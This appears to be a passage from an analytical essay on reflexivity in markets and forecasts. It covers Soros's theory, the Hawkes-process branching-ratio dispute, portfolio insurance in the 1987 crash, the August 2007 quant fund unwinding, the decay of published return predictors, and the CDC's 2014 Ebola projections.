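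Soros exaggerates when he says that economists have "studiously ignored" reflexivity. Grunberg and Modigliani accounted for people's reactions to forecasts in 1954, and Lucas built his critique on people's reactions to policy. Lucas's models do exclude lasting mistakes that many people share. Bank runs also count against Soros's claim that there would be no reflexivity without fallibility, since depositors who expect a run can be right about everything and still ruin a sound bank. The claim fits booms like the conglomerate's better, because someone has to make the mistake of paying $67.50 for a share that will soon be worth $22.50.

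### Objections to the theory

Some critics say that Soros is stating the obvious. He partly agrees, and names several people who had the idea earlier, including Merton and the economist John Maynard Keynes, who compared financial markets to a beauty contest in which people try to guess the most popular choice. But Soros argues that the idea deserves attention because economic theory left it out. His argument is stronger against the efficient market hypothesis, the theory he attacks most often, than against economics as a whole. According to that hypothesis, prices already reflect the available information.

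A more serious problem is that the theory is hard to test. Soros says that positive feedback eventually reverses, but also that negative feedback can stop it at any time, and he does not say when either will happen. If prices keep rising, the boom has passed its test, and if they stop, it has failed, so it is difficult to think of a price history that would contradict the theory. Soros admits that his theory is pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards and says the same of the efficient market hypothesis, but he claims that his own theory explains and predicts events better. He offers his trading as evidence. He treats each investment as a conjecture and reconsiders it when prices move against him, and he reports that this worked in public markets but not in private equity, where investments are hard to resell. His record is good evidence that he could trade, but it doesn't show how much of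 his success came from the theory rather than from his judgment in applying it.

In the essay, Soros also proposed that social science should follow different methods and standards from natural science. He argued that a theory of markets can change how markets behave, whereas the invention of the airplane did not change the laws of aerodynamics. Eric Beinhocker disagreed in the same issue of the journal. By Soros's account, Beinhocker argued that the sciences form a spectrum and that researchers should study reflexivity across all of it, not only in the social sciences. Soros largely conceded in a postscript. He still wanted to separate social from natural science in the near term, to weaken the hold of rational choice theory, but accepted that doing so could cause more harm than good in the long run. He also wrote that much would depend on whether anyone could model reflexive feedback properly.

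### Price changes as aftershocks

Researchers had already begun to measure one kind of feedback, with a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. An earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while, and each of these can have aftershocks of its own. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, treated price changes in the same way. Their model, a Hawkes process, is

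λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ(t) is the rate at which price changes arrive at time t. The background rate μ stands for changes with outside causes, such as news. Each earlier change, at time tᵢ, adds φ(t − tᵢ) to the rate, and this addition fades over time. The area under φ is the branching ratio n, the average number of further changes that one change triggers directly.

If the branching ratio n is 0.8, an outside event triggers 0.8 further price changes on average, those trigger 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 4. Including the outside event, that makes five changes, four of them triggered by earlier ones, so n is also the share of price changes that are triggered this way. With n = 0.95, each outside event leads to an average of 20 changes, including itself. As n approaches the critical value of 1, this average grows without limit, and above 1 a single event can set off an endless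 cascade.

Filimonov and Sornette fitted this model to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, from 1998 to 2010. They used the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, which changed about 24 million times during regular trading hours. They estimated n separately for windows of 10 to 30 minutes, so they could treat the background rate as constant within each. They found that n was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002 and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007 onward. They attributed the rise to automated trading. To check whether n rose only because the market was busier, they scattered each day's price changes at random times, and concluded that activity alone could not explain the increase.

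They also compared two days in 2010 with similar price falls and trading volumes. On April 27, a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, and n hardly moved. On May 6, the day of the "flash crash", n rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95, and was already above its 95th percentile about fifteen minutes before the peak. This is consistent with news causing the first fall and traders' reactions to each other causing much of the second. It is weak evidence that n can predict crashes, because about one reading in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile in ordinary trading. The researchers also chose both days knowing what had happened.

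### The dispute over calibration

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found no rise in n. Their estimates stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. Filimonov and Sornette had used an exponential curve for φ, in which a price change's influence soon becomes negligible. Hardiman and colleagues found that this influence falls much more slowly, roughly as t^−1.15 for lags of up to about 1,000 seconds. On that curve, a price change's direct influence between 10 and 100 seconds later is 71 percent of its influence between 1 and 10 seconds later.

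A 30-minute window misses much of this long tail. As traders reacted faster after 1998, more of the influence fell inside the window, and n seemed to rise. To test this explanation, Hardiman and colleagues generated artificial data with n = 1 in every year and changed only the shortest reaction time, to match the real market. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to these data, the estimates were below 1 and rose steadily, much like the published ones. They agreed that short-term feedback had increased but did not agree that total feedback had.

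Filimonov and Sornette replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). Hardiman and colleagues had joined all the trading hours in each two-month period into one series and corrected for trading being busiest near the open and the close. But some days are two to five times as busy as others, and a model with the same background rate every day can fit a busy day only as a long chain of aftershocks. Filimonov and Sornette generated artificial price changes that arrived independently, at each day's actual average rate, so the true n was zero. Fitting a Hawkes process to them over two-month periods still gave values near 1 for almost all of the 14 years, and the standard check of the model's fit did not reveal the error. Joining two artificial series with n = 0.5 and n = 0.3 gave an estimate of 0.8.

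News can cause the same error. On September 18, 2007, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75 percent, when investors had expected 5 percent, and trading surged at once. Filimonov and Sornette argue that the method of Hardiman and colleagues counts much of this surge as aftershocks, although the announcement caused it.

Each group had now shown, using artificial data, that the other's method could produce the other's result even when that result was false, so neither simulation establishes the true n of the real market. Later work let the background rate vary while trying to keep it from absorbing real feedback. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, used a statistical criterion to choose how flexible the background should be, and strongly rejected n = 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette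 (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, found that assuming a constant background rate hardly affects the estimate for windows of up to two hours but can raise it by as much as 0.3 for windows that span days. This supports the short windows used in 2012, though those windows still cut off longer-lasting influence. The evidence now favors n below 1, but Sornette is an author of both later papers, so they are not an independent check.

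A brief burst of feedback can also make a calm market look critical. In simulations for *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026), n was 0.65 except during a brief episode when it exceeded 1. Over time n averaged 0.79, but the median estimate was 0.96, and a test could not rule out n = 1 in 86 percent of the simulated series. An estimate near 1 may therefore come from a market that is always close to instability or from one that was briefly unstable.

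The way exchanges record prices can also distort estimates of feedback. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, studied eight American stocks that trade on more than a dozen exchanges. A central processor combines the exchanges' quotes, which reach it at slightly different times. When a price rises by one cent, the processor often receives the new buying price from one exchange a fraction of a millisecond before another exchange withdraws its old selling price. The midpoint between the buying and selling prices then rises in two half-cent steps, and the model treats the second as triggered by the first. Lee estimated about three times as much triggering within one second from the raw data as from data with these brief steps removed. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so this finding does not settle the dispute about it.

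### What the branching ratio leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of n would not show that one price change caused another. Suppose a pension fund splits an order to sell a million shares into 500 parts to avoid alarming other traders. If each part moves the price, the model may count 499 of these moves as aftershocks, although one decision caused them all. Filimonov and Sornette mention both order splitting and imitation among traders as sources of what they measure. Lee points out that "triggering" in these models means that earlier changes help forecast later ones, not that they cause them.

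The model also leaves out beliefs and fundamentals. A program that updates its quotes a few milliseconds after a price change adds to n without anyone forming a new opinion of a company. Soros's loop is longer, running from a belief to a price, then to earnings or credit, and back to the belief. Filimonov and Sornette found their lowest values of n, around 0.3, during the last years of the dot-com boom, which many people would consider a good example of his theory. They explain that n measures feedback within minutes, while the herding behind such a bubble develops over years.

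To test the conglomerate story, a researcher would need several years of data on share prices, acquisitions and earnings. She would look for companies whose share prices had risen for reasons unrelated to their businesses, and check whether they then bought more firms with their shares and reported faster growth in earnings per share. She would also have to show that investors then paid even more for the shares because of this growth. She could not test any of these steps using only price changes a few seconds apart, even with millions of them.

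## When many traders use the same model: October 1987 and August 2007

A boom like the conglomerate's needs investors who misjudge a company, but investors can also ruin one another without having any opinion of a company if enough of them follow the same trading rule. People who design a trading rule usually test it by calculating the profit it would have made at past prices. They assume that their own trades would not have changed those prices, which is reasonable for one small fund. But if the rule does well, other funds will find it in the same data, and their combined trades may become large enough to move prices. A trade is crowded when so many similar investors hold the same position that their joint buying or selling moves the price against them.

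Crowding is hard to notice while money is coming in, because each new fund's purchases raise the value of what earlier funds own. The danger appears when a fund has to sell. Suppose five funds each have $100 million of capital, borrow $300 million and hold $400 million of the same group of shares. Their lenders limit each fund's holdings to four times its capital. Selling $100 million of these shares lowers the price by 1 percent.

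A sixth investor, who needs cash to cover losses on mortgage bonds, now sells a $100 million holding, and the price falls by 1 percent. Each fund's shares are now worth $396 million, so it has $96 million of capital and can hold at most $384 million of shares. It has to sell $12 million. Together the five funds sell $60 million, which lowers the price by another 0.6 percent and forces them to sell about $35 million more. Each round of selling is smaller than the last. By the time the selling ends, the price has fallen by about 2.4 percent, and each fund, though it owned no mortgage bonds, has lost about 9 percent of its capital.

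A fund that holds L times its capital has to sell about (L − 1) percent of its holdings for each 1 percent fall in price. If the funds held twice their capital, each would sell $2 million in the first round instead of $12 million. Ten funds at the original leverage would sell $120 million in the first round, more than the initial sale. Each round of sales would then be larger than the last until the funds had sold much of their holdings or outside buyers stepped in. No fund could have found this danger by testing its rule on past prices, because those prices come from years when fewer funds used the rule.

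### A formula for option prices

In October 1987, many large American investors were following a rule derived from a formula for the price of options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell one. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the formula in 1973, with help from Robert C. Merton, whose father had written the parable of the Last National Bank. For a call on a share that pays no dividends, with interest rates at zero, it is

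C = S·N(d₁) − K·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share price, K the fixed price at which the holder may buy, T the time left in years and σ the volatility, a measure of how much the share price varies over a year. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d.

N(d₁) is also the number of shares a trader must hold to imitate the option. If she keeps adjusting her holding to this number as the share price moves, she ends up with what the option would have paid, so the option should cost as much as the imitation. This works only if she can trade at every price the share passes through, at no cost and without moving the market.

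If S and K are both $100, the option has a year to run and σ is 0.2, the formula gives $7.97. If the option sells for $9, a trader can sell it, replicate its payoff by starting with 0.54 of a share, and keep the $1.03 difference. As more traders do this, their trades push the option's price toward $7.97, whatever it was before they knew the formula.

MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, studied this process at the Chicago Board Options Exchange. They concluded that the theory succeeded because traders used it in arbitrage like this and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered a pattern already in the prices.

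The formula was therefore partly self-fulfilling, but an arbitrary one could not have worked. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that MacKenzie himself rejects the "crude claim" that authoritative people could have made any formula work. If an authority had persuaded traders to sell the $7.97 option for $4, anyone who could imitate the option cheaply would have bought from them and taken their money. Healy also finds it uninteresting to say only that markets consist of what people do, since that is true of every social practice. The more interesting claim is that a particular formula changed prices, which researchers can check by comparing prices before and after traders adopted it.

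### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Portfolio insurance used the same reasoning to imitate a put option. A pension fund that wanted to limit its losses hired a firm to sell index futures as the market fell. Index futures are contracts to buy or sell a whole share index at a later date, and selling them offsets part of the risk of owning shares. Suppose the index is at 100 and the fund wants the protection of a one-year put at 90. With zero interest and σ at 0.2, under the formula, it sells futures against 27 percent of its shares at once. It raises that to 46 percent if the index soon drops to 90 and to 69 percent if it drops to 80. The fund has to sell more as prices fall further, whatever the reason for the fall.

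The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, reported that the assets under portfolio insurance more than quadrupled during 1987. Pension funds that bought it typically put more money into shares because they expected to get out quickly if prices fell. This buying helped raise share prices before the strategy contributed to their fall.

The decline began on Wednesday, October 14. The government reported a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than investors had expected, and members of Congress filed a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. On Monday, October 19, the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell by 22.6 percent, compared with 12.8 percent on the worst day of 1929.

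Portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion that Monday, more than 40 percent of the volume excluding market makers' trades. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares. One institution sold 13 batches of shares, each worth almost $100 million, before it stopped at about two o'clock. The insurers still sold only a small fraction of the amount their formulas prescribed. Other traders could predict that more sales were coming, so they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. They were responding to a forecast, and the insurers then had to sell into a market that had already fallen further.

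Index arbitrageurs carried the pressure from futures to shares. When futures became cheaper than the shares in the index, they bought the futures and sold the shares. Some of these price gaps were false because many shares had not yet traded at Monday's opening. The index still used Friday's prices for those shares, so the futures looked cheaper relative to the index than they were. A committee of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the main futures contract traded, also questioned this "seeming discount" in its *Final Report* (1988).

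### How much of the fall did the insurers cause?

The insurers' sales could move prices more than their share of trading suggests, because the insurers sold at whatever price they could get and few buyers had the money to absorb such sales. They sold about $6 billion, roughly a seventh of the $41 billion of shares and futures that changed hands on the two main exchanges that Monday. The specialists, who were responsible for keeping trading orderly on the New York Stock Exchange, started the day with enough money to buy at most $3 billion of shares. The Brady Commission wrote of an "illusion of liquidity". Each insurer had assumed it could sell easily, which would have been true if the others had not been trying to sell too.

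At 12:15 on Tuesday the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading, which shut most of the insurers out of the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after one o'clock, the insurers began selling again, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This suggests that the insurers' selling was pushing stocks down, but the suspension also removed a cheap alternative to buying shares and took the alarming futures prices off traders' screens. Either change could have raised share prices even without the insurers.

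Markets abroad fell too. London was down 10 percent by midday on Monday, before New York had opened, although some of the sellers in London were American fund managers trying to sell before others did in New York. Ruder (1988), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, attributed the steep fall in Monday's last hour of trading mainly to panic selling in many different shares and a lack of buyers. The official studies differed so much that people compared them to *Rashomon*, the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

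The trading records make it very likely that portfolio insurance made the fall faster and deeper. They cannot show how far prices would have dropped without it, because the first sellers had other reasons to sell and many later sellers were reacting to the fall itself.

The insurers' model assumed they could sell at every price as the market fell, and their own sales helped make that impossible. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use that word for cases like this, where using a model undermines its assumptions. Option prices also changed after the crash, a history MacKenzie follows in *An engine, not a camera* (2006). If the formula were right, a single value of σ would fit every option on an index. But since 1987, puts that pay out only after a steep fall have cost more than the formula gives when σ is set to match other options, because traders now allow for falls so sudden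 that they can't trade on the way down. Traders had at first moved prices toward the formula by using it, but their use of portfolio insurance then helped cause a crash that moved prices away from it.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Twenty years later, in the second week of August 2007, a group of hedge funds suffered heavy losses although they did not share a formula. Their computers bought shares in hundreds of companies and sold short an equal amount of shares in hundreds of others, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would have little effect on them. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Some of the most successful funds were down 5 to 30 percent for the month so far. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day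 should never happen in the lifetime of the universe, so the funds' risk models must have been wrong.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' trades. They simulated a simple strategy that such a fund might use and applied it to almost all American shares priced between $5 and $2,000. The amount it invests in share i each day is proportional to

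wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − Rₘ)/N

where Rᵢ is the share's return on the previous day, Rₘ is the average return of all N shares, and a negative wᵢ is a short position. If the average share rose by 1 percent yesterday, the strategy shorts one that rose by 3 percent and buys an equal amount of one that fell by 1 percent. It makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse. It loses money when they continue, as they do when a large fund keeps selling the same shares for several days, so Khandani and Lo could use its losses as a sign of forced selling.

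The strategy had been getting less profitable for years. It earned an average of 1.38 percent a day in 1995, 0.44 percent in 2000 and 0.15 percent in 2006, before trading costs, which would have been enormous. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition, better technology and calmer markets, among other causes. Meanwhile, investors put large sums into funds of this kind, and the average fund in their database grew from $62 million in early 1994 to $229 million in July 2007.

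Managers whose strategy starts to earn less can maintain their returns by borrowing more. Khandani and Lo measure leverage by adding long and short positions and dividing by capital, so a fund with $25 million that holds $100 million on each side has leverage of 8 to 1. They calculated that an investor with the basic 2 to 1 leverage in 1998 would have needed almost 8 to 1 in 2006 to earn the same average return. The table shows the strategy's daily returns at that leverage, in percent, next to those of the S&P 500.

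| August 2007 | S&P 500 | Strategy at 2 to 1 | Strategy at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42 | +0.50 | +2.01 |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62 | −1.16 | −4.64 |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44 | −2.83 | −11.33 |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95 | −2.86 | −11.43 |
| Friday 10 | +0.04 | +5.92 | +23.67 |

By Thursday evening, the fund with leverage of 8 to 1 had lost about a quarter of its capital in three days. It would finish Friday about 7 percent below its Monday evening level if it kept all its positions, but about 16 percent below if it halved them on Thursday night. Many managers cut their positions, to limit their losses or because their lenders required it, and so missed part of the recovery.

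Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold a portfolio of this kind in a hurry on Tuesday and Wednesday. It may have needed cash because it also owned mortgage securities, which had done badly in July. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares they had shorted, so those funds lost money on both. They responded by cutting their own positions, which caused Thursday's losses. By Friday the selling was over, and bargain hunters may also have bought shares.

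The price record fits this account. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so the selling probably didn't come from large ordinary share portfolios. Bad news about companies would have lowered prices for longer than three days. The losses were worst among several groups of medium-sized companies, where such a strategy is most practical, because it earns little on the largest companies and the smallest are hard to trade in bulk. In August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was losing heavily on bonds, the simulated strategy made money on most days. Khandani and Lo suggest that far less capital and borrowing were tied up in it then.

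Khandani and Lo observed share prices, market indexes, press reports of losses and data that some hedge funds chose to publish. From these they inferred the forced sale, the reason for it and the amount of leverage, and they called their conclusions tentative. They also considered that several managers might have independently decided to borrow less at the start of August, without realizing how many others held the same positions. Daily prices aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but in both, the losses spread because the funds had similar portfolios.

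In a follow-up paper, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades from July to September 2007. They simulated five portfolios built on well-known measures, such as the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, and a version of the earlier paper's strategy that traded every five minutes. The results suggested that someone had begun unwinding such portfolios in July. There was a short burst of selling on August 1, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on Monday, August 6, from the opening until about 1 p.m. The daily simulation had shown a profit that Monday, but the five-minute version lost money.

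The later paper adds a second cause. Some hedge funds had acted as unofficial market makers, buying what others were selling and holding it briefly, but unlike an exchange's specialists, they had no duty to continue. Khandani and Lo suspect that these funds withdrew on August 8, after losing money on the two previous days, when other funds most needed buyers. By the close on August 13, all five portfolios were within 2 percent of their value on the morning of August 8. The evidence is indirect, but the finer data make a wave of forced sales more plausible than a lasting failure of the funds' models of share returns.

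Khandani and Lo's 2007 paper uses a thought experiment to explain why a sound model would not have protected anyone. Many funds buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. The rule is meaningless, but if one large fund has to abandon it quickly, all the others lose money. The loss depends on how much money is invested using the rule and how fast the first fund leaves, so this risk is hard to estimate from a fund's past returns. Knowing about the danger may not help much, because if all managers agreed to borrow less, each could gain by breaking the agreement and reporting better returns than the rest.

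### Returns that fade after publication

Crowding can also erode a strategy's profits over years without a crash. Finance journals have published many predictors, which are features of companies, such as a low share price relative to earnings, that went with higher returns in past data. If enough traders read about a predictor and buy shares with that feature, they raise the price and lower the return that later buyers can expect, which makes the published finding a self-defeating forecast. But the return may also fade because the original pattern was due to chance, since researchers who try hundreds of variables will find some that worked by luck.

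In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) separated the two explanations by dividing the returns of 97 predictors into three periods. The first is the original researchers' sample. During the second, from the end of that sample to publication, luck should no longer have raised the returns, but few traders could have read the study. The third begins at publication. Compared with the first period, returns were 26 percent lower in the second and 58 percent lower in the third. A predictor that earned 1 percent a month in the original sample would therefore have earned 0.74 percent in the second period and 0.42 percent in the third.

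McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent as an upper bound on the statistical bias, since some traders may have learned of a predictor before it was published. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who had read the research. In a 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, they estimated declines of about 10 and 35 percent. Their estimate of the bias more than doubled between the two versions, while the part they attributed to traders rose from about 25 points to 32.

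Returns remained higher for predictors concentrated in shares that are risky or hard to trade, as one would expect if traders were removing the easy profits first. Returns also fell further after publication for predictors that had looked best in the original sample. This is weaker evidence of the effect of trading, because the luckiest findings should fall furthest even if nobody trades on them. The subtraction also has a weakness, because the third period is always the latest, and trading profits can shrink over the years for reasons that have little to do with any particular article, as the simulated strategy of Khandani and Lo shows.

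*Why and how systematic strategies decay* tested both explanations by looking for features of a predictor that show in advance how much its Sharpe ratio, the return per unit of risk, will drop. The year of publication explained 30 percent of the differences between predictors, and each later year added 5 percentage points to the drop. Either explanation could account for this, since later researchers had more competitors in the market and more computing power for trying out variables. The other important features, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, pointed to overfitting, in which a rule fits chance patterns in its sample. This makes it harder to attribute the whole 32 points to traders.

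An investor can estimate what a published predictor will earn by cutting its original return by half or more, without knowing why the return fell. But she needs to know why to judge the risk. If the original return was luck, traders may never have crowded into the same shares. If traders competed it away, many of them probably still hold the same shares, perhaps with borrowed money, and any of them may have to sell in a hurry.

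## The Ebola projections of 2014

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million cases by January 20, 2015, if nothing changed. The whole epidemic, which also struck Guinea and lasted into 2016, ended with about 28,600 reported cases. Officials said their warning had helped prevent a catastrophe, while critics said the model had exaggerated the danger.

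### How the projection worked

People catch Ebola from the body fluids of patients and of the dead, so nursing a relative at home or washing a body for burial is dangerous. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, built a spreadsheet model that sorts patients by how well they are isolated. A patient in a hospital or Ebola treatment unit infects 0.12 other people on average. A patient at home or in a community shelter infects 0.18 if carers take precautions, including a safe burial if he dies. Without isolation, he infects 1.8. In late August, by their estimate, 10 percent of patients in Liberia were in treatment units, 8 percent were in safer community settings and 82 percent had no effective isolation. The average patient therefore infected

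0.10 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 1.8 ≈ 1.5

other people, and an epidemic grows whenever this number is above 1.

The modelers adjusted the infection rates, the share of patients in each group and the number of cases arriving from elsewhere until the model matched the cases reported up to late August. They then extended the trend, assuming no additional aid and no change in how people cared for the sick or buried the dead. The projected total rose from about 8,000 cases at the end of September to 550,000 on January 20, roughly six doublings in 16 weeks. With a moderate slowdown, to one doubling every four weeks, the total would have reached only 128,000.

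The modelers multiplied their projection of 550,000 cases by 2.5 to account for unreported cases, which raised it to 1.4 million. Their model implied that patients in Liberia occupied 143 beds on August 28, but experts put the number at 320, which suggested that the epidemic was larger than reported. The ratio of those two figures is closer to 2.2, and after the correction the model implied 367 beds, more than the experts' figure. The modelers based the factor on a single day in Liberia and applied it to both countries for almost five months.

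The model's early estimates were close to the reported totals. It estimated 2,618 cases in Liberia by September 9, when the reported total was 2,407, and 1,505 in Sierra Leone by September 13, when the reported total was 1,620. Lucas had warned that a model's past accuracy does not guarantee accurate predictions once behavior changes. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that people might spontaneously change their burial practices or their contact with the sick, and wrote that it might be better to project only about three months ahead.

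They also published scenarios in which the response improves. In one, the share of patients in treatment units or safer community settings rises in steps to 70 percent by late December. The average patient then infects about 0.65 others, and the epidemic shrinks about as fast as it had grown. In another, only the treatment units expand. Liberia's epidemic then peaks at 1,335 new cases a day if the expansion starts on September 23, and at 4,178 if it starts a month later.

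At the press briefing on September 23, CDC director Tom Frieden told reporters, "These are not projections," although the paper called them projections. According to the transcript (CDC, 2014), he was confident that the worst figures would not come to pass, because the data were weeks old and help was already arriving.

### Where the projection failed

The size of the error depends on which numbers one compares. The Associated Press, in *CDC's top modeler makes estimates and courts controversy*, called the estimate of 1.4 million cases 65 times worse than what happened, since about 21,000 cases had been reported by mid-January. But the estimate also included unreported cases. The projection without that correction was 550,000, about 26 times the reported count.

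Almost all of the gap between projected and reported cases came from Liberia. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compares the two figures for Liberia and Sierra Leone on December 27. The model had projected 226,000 cases in Liberia, which reported 8,012, and 7,600 in Sierra Leone, which reported 9,409. Sierra Leone therefore reported more cases than the model projected with no further action, even though aid was arriving. A model that leaves out people's reactions can still underestimate cases if its initial growth rate is too low.

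In the same update, CDC lowered its correction for unreported cases from 2.5 to 1.5 in Liberia and 2 in Sierra Leone. It attributed the change to better data collection, so 2.5 may have been right in August. Even if 2.5 was too high, the correction explains none of Liberia's 28-fold gap, because neither figure for December 27 includes it.

### Why cases in Liberia fell

Some Liberians had changed their behavior before CDC released its projection on September 23. In Lofa County, where Ebola first entered the country, cases peaked in the week ending August 16 (Sharma, Heijenberg and colleagues, 2014, *Evidence for a Decrease in Transmission of Ebola Virus*), so the projection cannot have caused the decline that followed. Health workers there had built a treatment unit without high, opaque walls so that people would fear it less, and they let relatives visit. Some communities had been washing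 their dead and burying them in secret. According to *Epidemiological and Surveillance Response to Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak in Lofa County*, the rapid rise in deaths made them reconsider, and they began to cooperate with health workers.

About half of Liberia's reported cases were in the county that includes Monrovia, the capital, according to *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases* (Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, 2014). In early September, the city had 240 treatment beds and needed 1,000, according to *A country and its capital are overwhelmed with Ebola cases*, by the World Health Organization (WHO). The aid group Médecins Sans Frontières had opened a new unit there on August 17, and others followed. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* notes that cases in the county fell after health workers isolated large numbers of patients in late September and removed bodies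 promptly. Nationally, according to CDC, cases peaked at about 600 a week in mid-September and declined markedly from mid-October.

The treatment units the United States had promised came too late to explain this. On November 5, before any of them had opened, Michigan Public (2014) reported that many existing Ebola wards already had empty beds. The American military eventually built 11 units in Liberia. They treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and nine treated none, according to Stars and Stripes' *11 US Ebola treatment centers treated only 28 patients*, which cites the *New York Times*. Other foreign aid probably helped, including the units aid groups opened in August and September and the burial teams the American government paid for.

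Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, used the CDC model to estimate how many cases treatment units and community measures had prevented in Liberia between September 23 and October 31. They estimated that 20 percent of patients had been in treatment units and 35 percent in safer community settings. Without the treatment units, the model gives 2,244 more cases. Without the community measures, which include safe burials, it gives 4,487 more, and without either, 9,097 more. However, nobody had counted the 35 percent, and Washington and Meltzer had adjusted the shares until the model matched the reported cases. If people were avoiding the sick, the effect would therefore appear in the model as isolation.

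Their results are more useful as evidence of when the epidemic fell behind the projection. If nobody was isolated after September 23, their refitted model gives about 15,300 cases by October 31, while the original projection for that date was 23,000. So the epidemic was probably already well behind the projection on the day CDC released it.

Growth might also have slowed without anyone being more careful. Ebola spreads mostly among relatives and carers, so an outbreak can run out of new contacts in a village long before it has infected much of the country. The spreadsheet barely accounts for this, because it reduces new infections in proportion to the share of the national population already infected, which is only 5 percent at 226,000 cases. In November 2014, researchers still disagreed about what was happening. In *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, Chowell, Simonsen and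 colleagues (2014) found that results differed between models on whether Liberia's epidemic was slowing.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributed. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a later review, notes that their effects are hard to separate because many measures began at the same time. The timing suggests that Liberia's cases fell mainly because people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and because patients were isolated in units that had opened by September. Both would have made the projection wrong even if CDC had kept it private.

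### Did the warning work?

CDC's leaders considered the projection a success. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, called the model key to making the American and global response faster and larger. They credited its 70 percent target with prompting the contracts for burial teams and the creation of community isolation facilities. Martin Meltzer, who led the modeling, told the Associated Press, "I am not sorry," and Keiji Fukuda of WHO told the news agency that the estimate had "galvanized countries". Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues reported in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion in aid by March 2015, almost half of it from the United States.

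Critics thought the projections' harms outweighed their benefits. Aaron King, a disease modeler at the University of Michigan, warned that people lose confidence in public health when officials raise false alarms. David Ozonoff, of Boston University, argued that calling an estimate's purpose motivational amounts to saying that the estimate isn't scientific. Columbia Journalism Review blamed the press for covering the worst case as though it were quite probable. On October 1, Liberia's president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, dismissed the American forecast as wrong and said that the epidemic was stabilizing (KFF, *Liberian President Says U.S., U.N. Grim Ebola Forecasts Wrong, Epidemic Stabilizing*), and the later case counts support her.

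The nearly empty American treatment units are the best evidence that the projection misled planners. But when the United States promised them, Monrovia had far too few beds, and nobody could be sure that cases would keep falling. The decision to construct buildings that took months to finish may have been more to blame than the projection. In the model's scenarios, each month of delay could double or triple the daily cases at the peak, which was a reason to prefer measures that could start within days.

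The projection of 1.4 million cases was a conditional forecast, and its condition failed because people changed their behavior and aid arrived. It was self-defeating only if the warning itself prevented cases. Comparing the projection with the final count cannot show whether the warning did, because the count would have been far lower whether the warning had worked perfectly or had changed nothing and the epidemic had slowed for other reasons.

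### Comparisons that could settle more

A scenario that includes the response tests the model more fairly because its assumptions are closer to what happened. Frieden and Damon wrote that, with urgent action, the model had predicted 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by January 21, 2015, and that 8,500 to 24,000 occurred. The upper figures allow for unreported cases. For reported cases alone, the prediction was about 18 percent too high, a much smaller error than the 28-fold one.

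The agreement is less impressive than it looks, though. Frieden and Damon assumed that the measures began on September 24, a month later than in the scenario that Meltzer and colleagues had published. In the other published scenario, only treatment units expand, starting on September 23, and Liberia peaks at 1,335 new cases a day. The real peak was about 86 a day, and it came before the expansion was due to start. Someone who knows the outcome can choose the scenario that fits. A proper test would first measure the share of patients isolated each month, put those shares into the model and only then compare the results with the case counts. Frieden and Damon instead inferred from the similar curves that isolation had followed the assumed course.

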